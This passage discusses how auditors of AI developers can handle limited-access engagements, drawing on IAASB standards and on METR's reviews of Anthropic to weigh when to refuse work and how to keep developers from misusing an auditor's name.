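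Supporters of partial scrutiny reply that the alternative is often only the developer's own account. Brundage and colleagues accept that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields, but think it gives meaningful evidence compared with self-assessment. METR's first review of Anthropic supports this view, since METR's questions led the company to correct its report.

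Accounting standards partly support the critics. The IAASB standard requires auditors to turn down an engagement if the client's restrictions would force them to disclaim an opinion, unless they are legally obliged to accept. This seems right when a developer commissions the work, because the developer would get to use the auditor's name while providing almost no evidence. The rule is less persuasive when a customer or regulator commissions a review that the developer didn't want, because refusing the work would mostly protect the developer.

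Auditors can also limit how developers use their names. The IAASB's framework directs an auditor to demand that a company stop using the auditor's name improperly, and to consider warning anyone who may have relied on it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company publishes a summary of an audit, the auditor should attest that the summary is fair. A contract could also bar the developer from quoting only part of the conclusion.

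When a developer commissions work, the auditor can ask whether the access offered could produce an unfavourable finding and whether the contract would let the auditor publish it. METR's later review of Anthropic's staff survey meets the first test but meets the second less clearly, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication. An auditor should refuse an offer that fails either test.
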